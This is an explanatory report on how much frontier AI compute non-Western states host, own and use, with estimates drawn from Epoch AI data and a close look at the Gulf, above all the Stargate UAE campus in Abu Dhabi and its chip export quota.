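# Compute infrastructure investment by non-Western states and control over frontier compute

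## What is frontier compute, and what does controlling it mean?

Computing power, or compute, is one of the three technical inputs to artificial intelligence. The other two, data and algorithms, are easy to copy and send, while compute comes from physical machines. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) used that difference to argue for governing AI through its hardware. A seller or a government can deny a user access to chips, a large installation is hard to hide, its capacity is easy to measure, and very few companies can make the parts. Governments in the Gulf, China, India, Southeast Asia, Latin America, Central Asia and Africa are now paying for, hosting or subsidising data centres for AI. Many of them want sovereign compute, meaning capacity under their own control. How much control they get depends on what the machines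 can do and who else has influence over them.

Frontier compute is computing capacity large and advanced enough to develop the most capable AI models of its time. The threshold rises quickly. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to *AI scaling*, a page of short analyses from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware. Large sites take around two years to build. If the record keeps growing at that pace, a project that matches it when announced will have about a tenth of the record capacity when it opens.

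### Chips, clusters and data centres

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Nvidia's GPUs are the best known; Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and Huawei makes the Ascend line in China. Manufacturers pack the chips tightly to shorten the distance data has to travel. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack as a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as an ordinary server rack. Air cannot carry away the resulting heat efficiently, so modern sites run liquid coolant through plates fixed to the chips.

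A cluster is a set of chips that works as a single system. Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more buildings near each other, usually within 10 kilometres, that share a hardware owner or an operator and run AI hardware. A data centre is not always a single cluster, because its buildings may have no fast link between them, though one cluster may span several buildings. A country with 100,000 AI chips scattered over forty sites therefore does not have a 100,000-chip cluster, which makes a large difference for training.

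To train a model, each group of chips usually takes a share of the training data and calculates how to change the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. The groups then pool their results over the network and all begin the next step from the same updated weights, so no group can go ahead alone. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) explains that a single step can involve many millions of data transfers, and that one late transfer can leave chips idle across the whole job. The bigger the cluster, the more often some link or switch fails.

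Inference runs the finished model to answer requests or do work. It has no such bottleneck, because one user's request does not depend on another's. A company can copy the weights to many sites and serve each site's traffic with a modest group of chips.

How close together chips must be for training is changing. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 across several. Meta's method keeps the parts of the work that communicate most within a building and sends only exchanges that tolerate delay, about 11% of all traffic, between buildings. Google DeepMind has trained across greater distances, though at a much smaller scale. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes training a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over fairly ordinary links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second,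 by letting separate groups of chips, or "islands", compute for longer between exchanges. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds that a 10-gigawatt run could in theory be split over 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Elsewhere, Epoch AI's best guess was that single-site training would stay the norm for another two years, because single sites were growing fast enough. A state that wants to host frontier training still does best with one very large site, or a few with dedicated links between them.

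Location matters much less for inference, although engineers disagree about how much. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates inference as only moderately portable because it has to stay close to users. Epoch AI's calculations suggest that distance adds little delay for language models, because a signal from Texas reaches New York in about 12.5 milliseconds, while the model needs some ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer. Epoch AI seems right about chatbots and most office work, but Cruzes's caution holds for self-driving cars or AI-driven games. A data centre in Abu Dhabi or Johor can therefore serve customers on other continents. Machines abroad can also serve Emirati or Malaysian users about as quickly as local ones, so speed alone is a weak reason to host data centres.

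### Megawatts, H100-equivalents and dollars

Builders and analysts describe the size of a data centre in three units, and news reports often mix them.

The H100-equivalent expresses a stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, with the same computing speed. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's rate, 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> per second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures the peak speed listed on a data sheet. How much of that speed a user gets depends on memory, networking and software, so two stocks with the same H100-equivalent total may perform quite differently.

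IT power is the electricity available to the computers, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the whole facility needs 20 to 50% more for cooling and other overheads, and average consumption is 60 to 80% of capacity. If a press release gives a figure of "200 megawatts" without specifying which measure it uses, the facility's IT power remains highly uncertain.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, an entry updated on 18 November 2026 on a site under construction in Abu Dhabi, allows a conversion between all three. It projects the first phase, due in December 2026, at 200 MW of IT power, about 253,000 H100-equivalents and about $7.6 billion. The entry's count of capacity already running was zero. Dividing the projected figures gives these rates:

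- 1 MW of IT power supports about 1,265 H100-equivalents and costs about $38 million.
- 1 H100-equivalent needs about 790 watts of IT power and costs about $30,000, buildings included.

These rates depend on the chips installed, so they may not apply to other sites. For the full 1,000 MW, which Epoch AI projects for early 2028, the same entry gives about 2.02 million H100-equivalents, or 60% more computing per megawatt, because the later buildings would hold newer hardware. The dollar rate stays the same only because the method assumes $38 billion per gigawatt everywhere, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for construction. Epoch AI's cost figure is therefore its power figure multiplied by a fixed rate, and is little evidence of what anyone in Abu Dhabi has paid. The power figures are also estimates, and Epoch AI expects four in five of them to be within a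 factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The 200 MW first phase in Abu Dhabi would probably count as frontier compute. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took under 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and that some of those models advanced the frontier. At its theoretical peak, the Abu Dhabi phase would perform about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second and complete 10<sup>26</sup> in a little over two days. At a third of peak speed, it would need about a week.

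By that test the site easily qualifies. But a site big enough for one frontier training run can still be far too small to sustain a company at the frontier, because a developer also needs compute for experiments, failed attempts and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents for all purposes at the end of 2025. The first phase in Abu Dhabi is about a seventh of that.

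### Where control sits

A working data centre needs the cooperation of several parties. Some of them can stop it with a decision taken thousands of kilometres away.

| Layer | Typical holder | What the holder can grant, refuse or cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and manufacture | Nvidia, Google or Huawei, and the factories that make their chips | Can sell new chips and support, or withhold them |
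| Export permission | A government, above all the United States through its Bureau of Industry and Security | Can license a shipment, attach conditions to it, or refuse it |
| Ownership of the chips | A cloud company, a national technology group or a state fund | Can lease the chips out, sell or move them, or decline to renew a lease |
| Operation | The company that runs the machines or sells cloud services from them | Can admit customers, limit what they use, or suspend them |
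| Tenancy | The AI developer or public body that rents the capacity | Can choose which models to train or run, and whom to serve with them |
| Territory and power | The host state, on whose land the site stands | Can grant permits and a grid connection, refuse them, or shut off the electricity |

Control over the upper two layers mostly affects access to future chips, because refusing a licence does not by itself disable chips already installed. Sastry and colleagues stress how few firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication depends on, which gives those firms and their governments great influence over who receives the next generation.

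The operator has more immediate and precise control. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how operators could secure the site, keep records of use, verify who customers are, and restrict those who break the rules, all on a regulator's behalf. An operator can probably tell from billing and basic technical data how much compute a customer has used and whether the job was a large training run. It cannot see finer detail, such as the data in use, without access to the customer's code.

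The host state can stop every tenant at once by cutting the power, but that would not give it a working cluster or anyone's model. It has more leverage earlier, when companies are choosing where to build, because few countries have enough spare electricity. Thirty gigawatts, the upper end of what Epoch AI expected US AI data centres to need by late 2027, equals about 2.5% of China's average power generation and 90% of Britain's.

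*Beyond Training* (2026) reports a shorter scheme from Hawkins and colleagues, which separates three levels of compute sovereignty: the territory where the machines stand, the nationality of the cloud provider and the nationality of the chip vendor. The scheme is useful for comparing many countries at once, but it leaves out who owns the chips and who uses them. In Abu Dhabi, the owner and the user are likely to be from different countries: Epoch AI lists G42, an Emirati technology group, as the probable chip owner and OpenAI as the user.

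### Access and control

Access to compute means being able to use it, while control means being able to decide who uses it. Even the richest companies often use compute they don't control. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from cloud companies, including several of the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that own most of the world's AI chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from xAI, a direct competitor that kept ownership of the chips. A company can therefore work at the frontier with access alone, as long as its providers keep to their contracts.

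A government ministry that rents cloud capacity from an American firm has access to compute but almost no control over it. A state-backed group that buys chips and leases them all to a foreign developer has some control, but its own researchers may have no access.

Control also has a weaker form, the power to block the use of a site, and a stronger one, dependable use that no outsider can veto. Several of the parties in the table have the weaker form, but none can run a site alone. An owner needs an operator, power and replacement chips. Even Google, which designs its own chips and runs its own data centres and models, depends on outside factories and on its hosts' permission. Officials who speak of sovereign compute usually mean the stronger form, but they have often bought only the weaker one. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) points out that a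 government's legal authority over a data centre becomes real control only with enforcement power, company cooperation and suitable international agreements. Cruzes similarly distinguishes legal sovereignty from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to observe and run the system.

### Which states count as non-Western

"Non-Western" here means outside North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. US allies in East Asia, such as Japan and South Korea, serve only as comparisons. The label is loose, since it covers both China, the main US rival in AI, and the United Arab Emirates, which is building one of its largest sites around an American tenant.

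States usually control some layers and depend on foreigners for the rest, a condition that CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls "partial sovereignty". India, for example, trains models for its own languages on chips and clouds that come largely from US firms. The states also don't divide neatly into an American and a Chinese camp. Singapore works with both Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. Chinese firms market packages of models and hardware to foreign governments, and CSET names the Emirates and Saudi Arabia among the countries where such systems could run.

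*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarises a census of public cloud GPUs in which Lehdonvirta and colleagues grouped countries by what their hardware can do. The "Compute North" has enough capacity to develop AI, the "Compute South" can mainly run existing models, and the "Compute Desert" has no meaningful AI capacity. This classification puts China in the same group as the United States, apart from most other non-Western states.

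## How much AI compute do non-Western states host, own and use?

The Oxford census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues gives an early picture of where the world's AI hardware is located. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* summarises it as finding that a small number of countries hosted most of the advanced capacity. The census covered public clouds, so it is a good guide to where a start-up can rent a GPU. It measures national capacity poorly because its categories are based on what the hardware can do and give little indication of how much there is. It also excludes machines that a company keeps for itself or leases whole to one tenant, such as Colossus 1 in Tennessee or the site under construction in Abu Dhabi.

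Epoch AI has since published separate estimates of where AI chips are, who owns them and who uses them. For example, if an American cloud company owns chips in a Malaysian data centre and rents them to a Chinese developer, those chips count towards Malaysia's total by location, America's by ownership and China's by use. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, found that location and ownership also differ across the whole AI supply chain. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions in the chain, but only one of those activities takes place on Swiss territory. Vietnam hosts four positions, and its own firms hold one. Liu and Turobov add that neither hosting an activity nor being home to the company that runs it is enough to establish government control.

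The United States is far ahead by all three measures. China has between 5 and 10% of the world's AI computing speed, depending on what one counts. The other non-Western states together host at most 13%, and probably considerably less.

### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including the chips that China makes itself), and the remaining 18% in all other countries, according to Epoch AI's chip imports database. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists the database as last updated on 12 November 2026.

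The method relies on a manufacturing bottleneck. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the database, explains that companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Packaging joins a processor to its memory, and almost every chip must then leave Taiwan through customs. In principle, a country's stock is what it has imported, minus what it has re-exported, plus what it has produced. Domestic production matters mostly for China.

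Customs records give only a rough indication of how many AI chips a country imports. Most international trade data use six-digit product codes, and staff of the US Federal Reserve (2026) warn in a note that these codes mix AI products with others. The code for integrated circuits, for example, includes many components unrelated to AI. The US has a more detailed code for GPUs, but it covers far fewer imports than one would expect from the number of chips that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes for Nvidia. This is probably because many GPUs cross the border inside servers or on graphics cards, under a different code. Estimating chip numbers from trade data therefore requires judging how much of a server shipment consists of AI chips, and of which models.

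Chips may also be moved to another country after they arrive. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. An analyst who used only the Malaysian records would wrongly count about $3 billion of servers as still in Malaysia, and so greatly overstate how much compute the country hosts.

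Non-Western states hold at most about 13 percentage points of the remaining 18%. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, puts Europe's current share of world compute at roughly 5%, down from 6 or 7% in early 2025. Subtracting that share leaves about 13% for the Gulf, India, Southeast Asia, Latin America, Central Asia and Africa, together with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. This ceiling is rough because the European figure comes from a different method and counts power.

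That ceiling seems to be falling. 何 reports that 78% of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026 went to the United States. All other countries, including China, shared the remaining 22%, compared with 28% of all capacity since 2022. Their combined share fell even though governments outside the United States announced a great deal of construction in those years.

National shares of AI compute can change quickly because the stock is so young. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same rate, 60% of all AI compute is less than a year old. A country that bought nothing for a year would lose 60% of its share, and to keep its share it would have to buy one and a half times its existing stock. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents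 of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, as much as Epoch AI projects for the whole one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi in early 2028.

The largest sites are also concentrated. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that China had three of the world's 60 largest AI data centres in July 2026. More than 60 sites in Epoch AI's data then represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of deployed compute. The count includes both operating sites and those under construction, so it is unclear how much of the 12 million was in use in July.

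The Oxford census places both the United States and China in its "Compute North", but by these newer numbers the United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022. Capacity now varies so much within the "North" that membership is no longer a good guide to which countries can compete at the frontier.

### Who owns the chips

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) notes that the Chinese share had fallen.

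Epoch AI's ownership estimates start from chip sales. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* uses earnings reports, company disclosures, analyst coverage and news reports to estimate how many chips Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or delivered. Epoch AI then divides those chips among owners. This is easy for Google's TPUs, most of which stay with Google, and harder for Nvidia's chips, which have many buyers. Nvidia's commentary and analysts' estimates indicate that the top hyperscalers accounted for around half of Nvidia's flagship AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI splits that half between the companies using analysts' estimates and capital spending figures. For China, it uses Nvidia's reported revenue from Chinese customers. The published numbers are medians from simulations that allow for error at each step.

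The dataset puts companies based in mainland China in a single category, which, Epoch AI notes, does not mean that the Chinese government owns the chips. It has no category for the Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India or any other non-Western state. Companies from those states are counted in the 24% that remains after the five hyperscalers and China. That remainder also includes American firms such as CoreWeave and SpaceX and every buyer in Europe, Japan and South Korea. Non-Western owners outside China must therefore hold well under a quarter of the world's compute, and a single-digit share seems more likely given how much of the remainder American firms own.

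The 71% that hyperscalers own and the 72% that the United States hosts are different sets of chips. Only the ownership figure includes the many data centres that American companies own abroad, and only the location figure includes chips that CoreWeave or SpaceX keeps in the United States. A non-Western state can thus host a large amount of compute while its own companies own very little. Government control over that compute depends on the operator's nationality and on the law, which a later section covers.

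### Why estimates of China's share differ

Published figures for China's share of world compute range from about 5% to 18%. All of them draw on Epoch AI's work, and they can all be right because they measure different things.

| What the figure counts | China's share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Computing speed of chips that Chinese companies own | Just over 5% | End of 2025 |
| Power capacity of chips that Chinese companies own | About 11% | Early 2026 |
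| Computing speed of chips in China | About 10% | Chips acquired since 2022 |
| Number of chips in China | About 18% | Chips acquired since 2022 |

Europe 2031 puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute at 11.5% in gigawatts but around 5% in H100-equivalents, and explains that Chinese hardware needs more power for the same work. Dividing the share of computing speed by the share of power gives 0.43 for Chinese companies (5/11.5) and 1.07 for everyone else (95/88.5). Chinese-owned chips therefore deliver about 40% as much computing per watt as the chips that other companies own.

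Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts because it focuses on electricity grids and mainly compares Europe with the United States, where the hardware is equally efficient. This is reasonable for that purpose but misleading for a comparison with China, because training a model requires operations per second, and a less efficient chip performs fewer of them with the same power.

Counting chips overstates China's position even more. If China has 18% of the world's AI chips but 10% of the computing speed, the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. 何 attributes this to China's reliance on less powerful chip models and to export controls. A later section covers how China makes its own chips and how good they are.

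Chinese companies own just over 5% of the world's computing speed, but China hosts about 10% of it. Smuggling could explain most of the difference, because the ownership estimate leaves out chips that entered China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000, which it calculates would be roughly a third of China's total compute. That total would then be about 2 million H100-equivalents, or 10% of the roughly 20 million that manufacturers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. China's share would be about 8% at the low end of the smuggling range and nearly 15% at the high end.

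The match suggests that 10% is a better estimate than 5% for the share of compute physically in China, though it is not proof, because the two datasets cover different periods and use different methods. Even 10% omits the chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which Epoch AI counts as owned by the cloud companies. The figure may also overstate the compute available in practice. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, and H100-equivalents are based on its chips' rated speed, which they may not reach in use.

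### Planned capacity in a popular ranking

In 2025 the American data-centre company TRG Datacenters ranked countries by AI computing power in *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*. The ranking put the United States first with 39.7 million H100-equivalents, the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million, and Saudi Arabia third. China was seventh with 400,000.

Other outlets repeated the result. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Megaprojects Push UAE and Saudi to Global Frontlines in AI Development* cited the Emirates' second place as a sign of global competitiveness. Voronoi, a data graphics website, wrote that the ten leading countries "collectively operate" 496 clusters with computing power equal to 79 million H100s.

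Nobody operated compute on the scale the ranking gives. Its figure for the United Arab Emirates alone is more than the whole world had bought. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips ever sold amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that only 12 to 16 million of these were running.

TRG's own numbers reveal the problem. It also lists how many AI chips each country has, so one can divide the computing power by the chips:

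| Country | Computing power (H100-equivalents) | AI chips | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 188,000 | 123 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 54,000 | 133 |
| France | 2.4 million | 989,000 | 2.4 |
| India | 1.2 million | 493,000 | 2.4 |
| China | 400,000 | 629,000 | 0.6 |

The ranking's figure for the Emirates works out to about 123 H100s for each of its 188,000 chips. No chip is that fast, and Google's TPUv7, one of the fastest in use, is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s. If all 188,000 chips had existed and each had been as fast as a TPUv7, they would have totalled about 430,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the ranking's figure.

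TRG's power figure for the Emirates, 6.4 gigawatts, also looks implausibly high against the world total. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips together needed a little over 10 gigawatts. A whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, which would put the world total at about 20 gigawatts. The Emirates would still have had nearly a third of the world's AI power capacity.

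The explanation is almost certainly that TRG counted planned systems. Its data came from a collection that Epoch AI then called "AI Supercomputers". Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the page that now describes the collection, warns that planned systems are subject to change and deserve less confidence. In May 2025 The National (2025), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, described Stargate UAE as one gigawatt of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Those five gigawatts would account for most of TRG's 6.4. The chip count is probably low because developers announce a campus's power long before anyone knows which chips it will use, so the plans added to the computing total but not to the number of chips.

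Eighteen months after the announcement, the site had no capacity in operation. The first phase, which Epoch AI expected in December 2026, would be about 1% of the 23.1 million H100-equivalents in the ranking, and the full gigawatt would be about 9%. The Emirates has some operating capacity in other data centres, but nothing suggests that its total reaches a tenth of TRG's number.

The error also disadvantages China in the ranking. Epoch AI's collection covered only 10 to 20% of the world's existing capacity in March 2025, and Chinese operators disclose little about their existing capacity and less about their plans. TRG's figure of 400,000 for China is about a fifth of the 2 million that the smuggling estimates imply. So the ranking compares what Gulf developers had announced with the part of China's existing hardware that outsiders could verify. Federal Reserve staff used Epoch AI's cluster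 data more carefully, putting existing and planned capacity in separate charts, labelling the Chinese figures a lower bound, and leaving China out of the chart of plans.

Europe 2031 lists 16 gigawatts of planned capacity in announced projects of a gigawatt or more: 5 gigawatts in the Emirates, 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, 5 in India and 2.5 in Brazil. That equals more than half of the roughly 30 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity it counts worldwide at the start of 2026, but only a little over 4% of the approximately 370 gigawatts it expects by 2031. Europe 2031 forecasts that all countries outside the United States, China and Europe, a group that includes South Korea, Canada, Japan and Australia, will together have around 11% of world capacity by the end of the decade. The forecast assumes that developers will mostly build what they have announced, which Europe 2031 considers a riskier assumption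 for multi-gigawatt projects in this group than for those in the United States or Europe.

Delivered chips may not be running yet. Nvidia and its competitors record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be a firm that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre, where installation takes weeks or months. Because of this delay, Epoch AI's estimate of operating compute at the end of 2025 is 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents below its estimate of sales, a gap two to four times China's stock. Sales figures could overstate working capacity by a much larger proportion in a country that has just received its first large shipment.

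### Who uses the compute

Data on use are the thinnest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five developers, all of them part of American companies, and counts everything they use for research, training and inference, whether they own it or rent it. Its median estimates for December 2025, with 90% ranges, are:

- OpenAI: 1.74 million H100-equivalents (1.25 to 2.19 million)
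- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million (1.01 to 2.55 million)
- Anthropic: 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million)
- Meta Superintelligence Labs: 1.00 million (0.61 to 1.64 million)
- SpaceXAI: 0.62 million (0.55 to 0.70 million)

The range for OpenAI is fairly narrow because the company has disclosed the electrical power of its data centres. Google and Meta do not reveal how they divide their chips between their AI laboratories and the rest of their business, so their ranges are wide.

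The five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 to 51% of the compute running worldwide at the time. Chinese companies together owned a little over 1 million, excluding smuggled chips, which is about as much as Anthropic alone had available. Much of the world's remaining compute ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). People and companies in non-Western states presumably use a good deal of this capacity, wherever it is located, but the explorer does not break down use by country.

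Training compute can be sorted by country, but only for models that developers have released. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the estimated training compute of the notable models in an Epoch AI database for each year. As of August 2026, the United States and China accounted for nearly all of it. Poleg includes only models with a numerical estimate, so the totals may omit developers that keep their training methods secret. Each model is assigned to its developer's country, regardless of where the chips are, and a model from organisations in two countries counts half for each. These choices are unlikely to hide a frontier model developed in a non-Western state other than China, because such a model would attract much attention.

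Non-Western states other than China have trained their own models, at a much smaller scale. The best-known large example is Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre, released in September 2023. The institute trained the model's 180 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Kaplan's upper bound for most of Anthropic's 2026 models is 10<sup>26</sup>, about 26 times as much. Some of those models may have used far less, so the true ratio could be smaller.

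The institute trained Falcon 180B on rented chips in Amazon's cloud. Jais, an Arabic and English model from 2023, was also trained on an American company's machines. The American chip company Cerebras developed it with G42 and a university in Abu Dhabi, and they trained it on a Cerebras supercomputer in California. The first version had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 395 billion tokens, which took about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a hundredth of Falcon 180B's total. By Poleg's rule, a model like this would belong half to the Emirates and half to the United States, even though the supercomputer was entirely in the United States.

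Elsewhere, developers have mostly chosen problems that need less compute. Indian companies have concentrated on smaller models for Indian languages. Singapore's recent SEA-LION models, for the languages of Southeast Asia, adapt open-weight models trained by foreign companies. This saves most of the cost, but it also means that the most expensive part of the work was done on other organizations' machines.

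More hardware would remove one obstacle to larger national models if national developers could use it. Running at a third of its peak speed, the first phase of Stargate UAE could repeat the full training run of Falcon 180B in a little over six hours, but its expected user is OpenAI.

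## What are the Gulf states building, and for whom?

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia account for just over half of the 16 gigawatts of very large projects that Europe 2031 listed in four non-Western countries. In both, the state provides land, grid connections and much of the money, while American companies supply the chips and account for most of the demand. In early December 2026, the first two buildings of the Emirates' main campus were complete but still being tested. Saudi Arabia's largest known sites were in early construction or out to tender.

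### The Abu Dhabi campus

In May 2025, during a visit by President Donald Trump, the American and Emirati governments unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt "UAE-US AI Campus" in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a first 1-gigawatt data centre and names G42 as the leader of a consortium with American partners. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* presented that gigawatt as the first foreign site of Stargate, the company's infrastructure programme. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI* quotes Talal Al Kaissi, a G42 executive, as saying that G42 was in "deep discussions" with other American hyperscalers about the remaining four gigawatts. American tenants were thus the campus's main customers from the start.

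The partners in Stargate UAE have different jobs:

- G42 leads the project and probably owns the chips. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the Emirati national security adviser and a brother of the president, controls the company.
- Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, constructs the buildings.
- OpenAI is the expected user, and Oracle is due to run the cluster with it.
- Nvidia supplies the chips and Cisco the network equipment. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, is also a partner.

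MGX, a state-backed investment firm that G42 and the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala set up in 2024, invests mainly abroad, in AI companies and data centres.

Satellite images show land clearing for the first two buildings in June 2025. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reports that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, Mubadala's chief executive, promised that December to deliver the first 200 MW in the third quarter of 2026. More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. The project missed that date. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reported on 8 December 2026 that Khazna had finished both buildings and was starting commissioning, in which engineers test power, cooling and networks before customers' work begins. The campus therefore probably had no AI capacity in normal use in early December, which is consistent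 with the zero in Epoch AI's entry of 18 November. Even after the tests, the buildings won't reach their projected computing power until they are full of chips.

Khazna's other large AI site, in the emirate of Ajman, was slightly further along. S&P Global (2025) describes 20 halls of 5 MW each, a total of 100 MW of IT power. Epoch AI notes that the project ran more than a year late. MEED, a trade journal that follows construction contracts in the Middle East, reported on 9 December that Khazna was preparing to hand the site over (*Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres*, 2026).

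The Emirates did have other data centres in operation. Chambers' *Power Generation, Transmission and Distribution 2026* (2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that the country's data centres used about 3 terawatt-hours in 2025, roughly 2% of national electricity. That is an average draw of about 340 MW for everything from bank servers to AI chips. By Epoch AI's rules of thumb for overheads and average load, the first phase of Stargate UAE would draw about 190 MW on average, increasing that total by more than half.

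Epoch AI's median estimate of January 2028 for the full gigawatt looks too early. It allows for a staggered start on eight more buildings, but its optimistic version has work on them beginning in December 2025. A year later, according to Telecompaper, Khazna was only starting to mobilise for the next phase. If all eight buildings started at once in December 2026 and took 18 months each, as the first two did, the gigawatt would be complete in mid-2028 at the earliest. Late 2028 now seems more realistic. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reports that in October 2025 G42 expected the full cluster in three years, which also points to late 2028.

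The other four gigawatts may not be built in one place. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that, according to six people who spoke to Reuters, Emirati officials were revising the plan after Iranian attacks on the Gulf. The new plan would likely be a network of data centres across the country, some of them underground, and the first phase would continue with added protection. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that it kept the project's details under review. Spreading the sites out would complicate training across them, though less than in a larger country, because most would be within a few hundred kilometres of each other.

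Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the full campus would use up to a quarter as much electricity as the UAE now consumes. This is plausible for a 5-gigawatt campus, since the Wood Mackenzie figures imply national consumption of around 150 terawatt-hours a year, and a quarter of that is a constant 4.3 gigawatts.

### The chip quota

Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary agreement that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. G42 would receive 100,000 of them a year, and American companies building data centres in the Emirates would receive the rest. These numbers came from unnamed people who knew the draft, so the final terms may differ. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* notes that even G42's share was far more than the previous US administration's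 rules would have allowed.

The quota matches the building plans well. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips are each about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so G42's yearly share of 100,000 would equal about 250,000 H100s, almost exactly what Epoch AI projects for the first 200 MW phase. The full 500,000 would fill about a gigawatt. Filling Stargate UAE from G42's share alone would take five years of deliveries, or somewhat fewer as newer chips draw more power each, and the 5-gigawatt campus depended on the American share.

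Exports were slower and smaller than the quota allowed. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell Ultra chips, about a third of its yearly share and enough for roughly 70 MW. Microsoft obtained separate licences for its own data centres in the UAE. In G42's statement on its approval, reproduced in AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports*, chief executive Peng Xiao promised that G42 would match in the United States what it built at home. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe how disputes inside the US government then held up the promised exports until the summer of 2026. In June, according to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE's Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, the Emirati embassy in Washington announced the delivery of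 a "first batch of advanced chips" but gave no details of them.

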